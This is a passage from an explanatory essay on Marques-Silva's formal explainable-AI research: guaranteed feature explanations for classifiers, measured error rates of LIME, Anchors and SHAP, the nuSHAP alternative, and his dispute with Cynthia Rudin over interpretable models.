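After Marques-Silva moved to Toulouse in 2019, much of his work was about which models can be explained quickly. He studied this with Martin Cooper, who worked on the complexity of explaining different classifiers. Some models, such as monotonic ones, can be explained without a solver. Suppose a lender's model is monotonic, so that a higher value of any feature never hurts the applicant. To test whether a set of features is sufficient, a program can keep those features fixed and set all the others to their lowest values, then to their highest. If the model gives the same class both times, it gives that class for everything in between,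 so the set is sufficient.

Yacine Izza worked on decision trees and on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. For a single tree, a program can check whether the fixed features rule out each leaf with a different class, so the deletion loop takes polynomial time. In a forest, one leaf doesn't determine the class, because other trees may outvote it. Finding an AXp is then computationally hard, and in 2021 Izza and Marques-Silva used a SAT solver for it. In 2022, Izza, Marques-Silva, Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey used MaxSAT for tree ensembles. According to Marques-Silva, careful encodings and fast MaxSAT solvers have made it possible to explain fairly complex ensembles.

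Xuanxiang Huang worked on feature relevance and on further classes of model whose explanations can be computed quickly. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one AXp, or equivalently in at least one CXp. All three features in the loan example are relevant, but a fourth feature that the classifier ignored would not be. Checking every AXp is impractical when there are very many, so the group adapted the two-solver loop from Marques-Silva's earlier work with Mikoláš Janota, in which one solver proposes candidates and the other looks for counterexamples. For random forests, this was orders of magnitude faster than giving the whole problem to a solver for formulas with "for all" and "there exists".

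By 2026 Huang was at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Ignatiev co-edited the proceedings of the 2026 SAT conference, where Marques-Silva gave his talk on explanation.

### Neural networks since 2019

In that talk Marques-Silva said there had been "no observable improvements" in computing plain AXps for neural networks since the 2019 paper. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) is the closest test of this claim. In it, Bassan and Katz computed plain AXps for networks with two hidden layers, of 30 and 10 neurons, that recognised all ten digits or ten kinds of clothing. The 2019 program was unavailable, so they rebuilt its method with a newer solver for comparison.

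Their own method looks for single pixels that can change the prediction. Any such pixel is a CXp by itself, so it must be in every AXp and needs no further test. With an hour for each digit, the method settled 40.4% more pixels than the rebuilt one, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller. This improvement makes his remark too strong if taken literally. But the networks were still tiny, and most runs on digits appear to have hit the time limit. When Bassan and Katz grouped neighbouring pixels and kept or dropped each group as a whole, every run finished, but the explanations were larger.

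Most recent progress has come from changing what counts as an explanation. The definition of a distance-restricted AXp replaces "every input" with "every input within a distance ε of v". If ε is 0.01 and brightness runs from 0 to 1, each pixel outside the explanation may change by at most a hundredth of the full range. The solver then has far fewer inputs to consider, and it can use methods developed to check whether small changes to an input can alter a network's prediction. Marques-Silva, Izza and Huang have also worked on these explanations.

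Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, computed abductive explanations for a digit-recognition network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Their program merges neurons that behave alike to produce a smaller network, whose output is a range that always includes the original's output. Any set of pixels that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the program can't show that a set is sufficient for the smaller network, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This method cut the average time per digit from 208 to 122 seconds. For a network that recognises traffic signs, the time fell from about six and a half hours to under three.

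*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) sped up the search by certifying many pixels at once as unnecessary. On one digit network, its explanations averaged 114 pixels and took 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for an earlier tool, VeriX+. On one traffic-sign network it was six times as fast, but its explanations were slightly larger. It also produced explanations for a small residual network, a deeper design that classifies colour photographs. Those explanations are sufficient within the chosen distance, but they may include pixels that an exact solver could remove.

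These results are consistent with his remark, because they concern a weaker guarantee. If a pixel outside the explanation changes by more than ε, the prediction may change too. The explanation also depends on ε. When no change within that distance can alter the class, the AXp is empty, and the user learns only that the prediction is stable within that distance.

Another way around the problem is to apply the definition to a sample of the model's inputs and predictions, ignoring its internals. Cooper and Leila Amgoud published work on this in 2023, and Marques-Silva has since worked on it too. This approach works for networks of any size, but the guarantee covers only the sample. Suppose the sample from the loan classifier consists of one approved applicant, (1,1,1), and one refused applicant, (0,0,0). Having a guarantor then counts as a sufficient reason for approval, although the classifier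 refuses applicants who have a guarantor but no income.

### Size and probability

Plain AXps can be too long to be useful, partly because they must hold for every input, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Leaving out these impossible combinations can only make a sufficient set easier to find. Marques-Silva co-wrote a 2023 paper on extracting and using this kind of background knowledge.

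A more common remedy is to relax the guarantee. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes a probabilistic explanation, which fixes some features, draws the others at random, and requires the prediction to stay the same with at least a chosen probability δ. Setting δ to 1 gives the original definition.

The relaxed version is often harder to compute, because adding a feature can lower the probability. Take a classifier that outputs yes when x1 is true or x2 is false, and the input (1,1), with all four inputs equally likely. With nothing fixed, the output is yes for three of the four inputs, a probability of 0.75. Fixing x2 alone lowers it to 0.5, and fixing x1 alone raises it to 1. If δ is 0.7, the empty set qualifies. But a deletion loop that first tries to remove feature 1 has to keep it, because {2} falls below δ. The loop then drops feature 2 and stops at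 {1}, which is not minimal. Even for decision trees, finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard, although finding a plain AXp takes polynomial time. The result also depends on the probabilities assigned to the inputs.

### Errors in the explainers

The guarantee also depends on the program that computes the explanation. In 2025 Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported bugs in PyXAI, a publicly available tool for formal explanations. A mistake in translating the model into logic, for example, can produce a wrong explanation even when the solver is correct. Marques-Silva accepts that formal guarantees matter only if people can check the programs for bugs. One response is to prove the explainer correct, much as he and two colleagues had done for a checker of SAT proofs. In 2023 he and Aurélie Hurault published work on certified explainers for the simpler case of monotonic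 classifiers.

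## His public case against SHAP, LIME and reliance on interpretable models

Marques-Silva argues that decisions with serious consequences need correct explanations, that the popular methods do not guarantee them, and that those methods err often enough to mislead people. He has made this case since 2019, and his wording has become blunter. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, the slides for a July 2026 talk at the knowledge representation conference KR, he called rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or Anchors a "myth".

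All three methods treat the model as a black box. They feed it inputs and record its predictions, but do not analyze how it works inside.

- LIME (2016) fits a simple linear model to the predictions for inputs near the one in question and reports the weight of each feature.
- Anchors (2018), by the same three researchers, Marco Túlio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, looks for a short rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction.
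- SHAP (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, gives each feature a score for its contribution to the prediction.

In the KR talk he said that the papers behind these methods, together with an article by Cynthia Rudin in favour of interpretable models, had been cited more than 120,000 times. He asked whether a "massive retraction" of papers should come next, and warned against using SHAP where the stakes are high.

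### Why he wants guarantees

In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) cite documents from the European Union, the OECD, UNESCO and the US and Australian governments as evidence that AI in high-risk settings must be trustworthy. They then add their own argument that trustworthy AI needs explanations with a guarantee of soundness. A rule that a bank must explain its refusals does not by itself require each explanation to hold for every possible applicant.

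They support it with an invented story. Clive's bank tells him that it refused his loan because he is between 30 and 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000. The bank has just approved his friend Bessie's loan and given her the same reasons. Neither of them can learn why the bank decided as it did from an explanation that fits both decisions. An AXp, whose features guarantee the prediction, cannot fit two opposite decisions by the same model.

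Two years later, in *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) could cite legislation as well as recommendations. He described lack of trust as the main obstacle to wider use of AI, and argued that explanations without rigour foster distrust in high-risk fields. In the KR talk, he complained that the EU's funding agencies were "averse" to supporting research on formal XAI.

His case concerns classifiers and similar predictive models in high-stakes use. The KR slides include a few remarks on language models, for example that hallucinations are a critical weakness, but he does not build an argument on these remarks.

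### How often the popular methods err

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) published the first test of these methods in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, on five data sets about income, loans, credit risk and reoffending. Each model had 50 trees per class, each at most three questions deep. The team generated an explanation for every distinct case, then used an SMT solver to look for any possible input that matched the explanation but received a different prediction. If the solver found one, they counted the explanation as incorrect.

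In a small example using a data set of zoo animals, the model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But the data also contain a toad that lacks all four, and the model classified it as an amphibian. The solver's explanation used six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The model classifies every animal with these six features as a reptile.

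The 2019 paper covers LIME and Anchors. Ignatiev added figures for SHAP in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020). The table gives the share of explanations that were incorrect and the average number of features in the Anchors explanations before and after the solver corrected or shortened them.

| Data set | Cases | LIME incorrect | Anchors incorrect | SHAP incorrect | Anchors size | Corrected size |
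|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Some of the other explanations were correct but included unnecessary features. On the German credit data, this was true of every correct SHAP explanation. By contrast, 97% of Anchors' explanations on the lending data were both correct and minimal. The checks took an average of under a fifth of a second on four data sets and 1.3 seconds on the German one.

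These error rates come from a strict test, in which an explanation fails if even one possible input is a counterexample, whether or not that input describes a real person. The test suits LIME and SHAP less well than some other methods, because they rank features without guaranteeing that the top few are enough to determine the prediction. To test LIME, the team had it select as many features as a minimal correct explanation contained, then treated those features as if they were meant to guarantee the prediction.

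Anchors comes closer to such a claim, but it doesn't offer certainty either. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, defines an anchor's precision as the expected share of matching inputs, drawn from a chosen distribution, that get the same prediction. The program estimates this share by sampling. An anchor can therefore have counterexamples and still have the 99% precision reported for it.

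*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), by Narodytska, Shrotri, Marques-Silva and two others, tested that promise directly. It used neural networks whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, which can be translated exactly into SAT formulas. A model counter, a program that estimates how many assignments satisfy a formula, then showed how often inputs matching an explanation got the same prediction. The test covered 300 cases from each of three data sets.

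Anchors reported a precision of about 0.99 on the income, recidivism and lending data. The precision the team found by counting was lower by an average of 0.34 for income, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.13 for lending. When the team counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features, the gaps shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

This is better evidence against Anchors than the first test, because it uses the method's own measure. But the count gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, including implausible ones, while Anchors samples from a distribution meant to resemble the data. That difference may explain some of the gap.

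Marques-Silva and Ignatiev overstate these results when they write that situations like Bessie and Clive's occurred with a frequency of up to 99.7%. That figure is the share of Anchors explanations on the German data that have at least one possible counterexample. It doesn't show that two real applicants received the same explanation for opposite decisions, or how often this would happen.

### The critique of Shapley values

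Other researchers had already found problems with the results of the SHAP program. From 2023, Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang made the more basic criticism that SHAP scores can mislead even when a program computes them exactly. They presented this criticism to a wide audience in "Explainability Is Not a Game", published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2024.

SHAP borrows its scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players, given the value v(S) that each group S could achieve by itself. In SHAP the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. With n features, the score of feature i is

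Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

summed over every set S that does not contain i. This is the same as fixing the features one at a time in a random order and averaging how much the output changes when feature i's turn comes.

For example, a classifier outputs 1 when x1 or x2 is true, all four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1,0). The only AXp is {1}, because x1 = 1 guarantees the output whatever x2 is. Feature 2 is in no AXp, so it is irrelevant in Marques-Silva's sense. The table shows the value of each set of features in SHAP's game, and in an alternative game where a set has value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise.

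| Features fixed | Average output | Guarantees the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1/2 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |

In SHAP's game, fixing feature 1 first raises the average by 1/4, and fixing it second raises it by 1/2, so its score is 3/8. Fixing feature 2 first lowers the average by 1/4, and fixing it second changes nothing, so its score is −1/8. Feature 2 therefore gets a nonzero score even though it is irrelevant. In the alternative game, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

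To find out how common such mismatches are, Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact scores for all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, on all 16 inputs to each.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
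| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% |

The comparison uses the absolute values of the scores. The percentages make the problem look more common than a user would find it, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1,664 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about 0.16%. The functions also come from a complete list, so they may not resemble the models people train.

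In 2024 Olivier Létoffé, a doctoral student at the Toulouse laboratory IRIT, devised a sharper example. A model with two yes-or-no features outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 1 − 6α if x2 = 0 and 1 + 2α if x2 = 1, where α is any nonzero number. For the input (1,1) the output is 1, and x1 alone guarantees it. Yet the SHAP score of x1 is 0 and that of x2 is α. Fixing x1 first raises the average output by α, fixing it second lowers it by α, and the two cancel. Since α can be arbitrarily large, so can the score of x2, even though x2 has no effect on the output when x1 = 1. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva later built similar examples with continuous and even differentiable models, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

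A defender of SHAP can reply that its scores measure how each feature shifts the average output, while Marques-Silva's sense of relevance concerns which features guarantee this particular prediction. In the first example, x2 = 0 does make an output of 1 less likely until we know x1, so a score of −1/8 is correct as a measure of that shift. Marques-Silva calls the score misleading because he expects it to show whether x2 is relevant in his sense.

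I think this reply succeeds against the first example but only partly against Létoffé's. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who used Shapley values for explanation in 2010, wrote that the scores would reflect any effect the features might have on the classifier's output. In Létoffé's example, x1 has a large effect but scores zero because opposite effects cancel. Zero is the correct average, but anyone who reads it as "no influence" will be wrong.

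### nuSHAP

Marques-Silva blames the choice of game rather than Shapley's theory, so he keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output. A first attempt used the probability that the predicted class stays the same, which solves Létoffé's example but changes nothing for Boolean classifiers such as "x1 or x2". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) therefore proposed the alternative game in the table above, which counts only the sets that guarantee the prediction.

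The idea resembles a measure of voting power from the 1950s, in which a coalition either has enough votes to win or does not. For the applicant in the earlier loan example, the new scores are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the home and the guarantor. The exact SHAP scores are 11/24 for income and 1/12 each for the other two, so the ranking is the same in this example.

Testing whether a set guarantees the prediction is too slow for complex models, and the formula may need very many tests. The group's tool, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores by sampling, with settings that keep each estimate within 0.0015 of the exact score with at least 98.5% probability. It also checks each set against a sample of inputs and predictions, such as the training data, instead of every possible input.

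In the KR talk Marques-Silva compared the top five features ranked by nuSHAP with the top five ranked by SHAP on 11 data sets, using a measure that is 1 when the two lists are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average was 0.84 for a small data set on iris flowers, 0.37 for the income data and 0.05 for coil2000, one of the larger sets. For a network trained on handwritten digits it was 0.0. nuSHAP was faster than SHAP on six data sets and slower on five. On the digits it took about a sixth of SHAP's time.

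He compared SHAP with nuSHAP and concluded that SHAP gives results "of very poor quality". But the comparison measures only how far SHAP's scores differ from nuSHAP's, and the two tools are designed to compute different scores. The result therefore counts against SHAP only for someone who already accepts the new game on which nuSHAP's scores are based.

The scores also depend on the sample. With the earlier sample of two loan applicants, where a guarantor alone seemed enough for approval, all three features score 1/3. In 2022 Marques-Silva and Ignatiev objected that black-box methods rely on training data, which may be unavailable or unrepresentative, and called direct reasoning about the model crucial. nuSHAP, however, drops direct reasoning to gain speed. Marques-Silva accepts that sample-based explanations have drawbacks and describes nuSHAP as a prototype.

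### The dispute over interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, shares Marques-Silva's distrust of explanations for black boxes but draws a different conclusion. In a 2019 article, she argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She wrote that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model itself. She added that on structured data with meaningful features, an interpretable model is often about as accurate as a black box. With a decision tree, for example, the explanation is the path of questions and answers that leads to the prediction.

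Marques-Silva objects that "interpretable" has no agreed, rigorous definition and that a path through a decision tree, read as an explanation, can contain many unnecessary steps. Suppose a tree computes "x1 or x2" by checking x1 first, and x2 only if x1 is false. For the input (0,1), the path is "x1 is false and x2 is true", but x2 being true is enough to guarantee the result. A tree that computes the "or" of 100 features by checking them in turn can give a path of 100 answers when one is enough.

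In "No Silver Bullet" (2023), Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that interpretable models must themselves be explained. They give the example of a bank manager, Mrs. Long, whose new interpretable AI gives applicants needlessly long reasons. They also cite experiments they published with Izza in 2020, in which decision trees built by leading learning programs often had unnecessary conditions in more than 80% of their paths.

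This redundancy is a smaller fault than those he finds in Anchors, because a path with unnecessary conditions still guarantees the prediction. The applicant gets a reason that is correct but too long. A program can shorten it to an AXp in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do for neural networks in general. His methods therefore work particularly well on the models Rudin recommends, and a bank could follow both his advice and hers.

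In July 2026 Marques-Silva nevertheless wrote that proposals to use interpretable models had been "largely discredited". He cited four papers, three of which he had co-written. Rudin co-wrote the fourth, *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025), with Hayden McTavish and three other colleagues. It starts from a related problem, that different trees can make identical predictions using different tests, and deals with it by converting trees into a common logical form. The paper tries to improve decision trees and does not argue for abandoning them. In a footnote Marques-Silva also criticises it as an example of the "highly inefficient solutions" that researchers still propose for trees, although fast algorithms exist. This complaint is about computing time and does not address Rudin's main argument.
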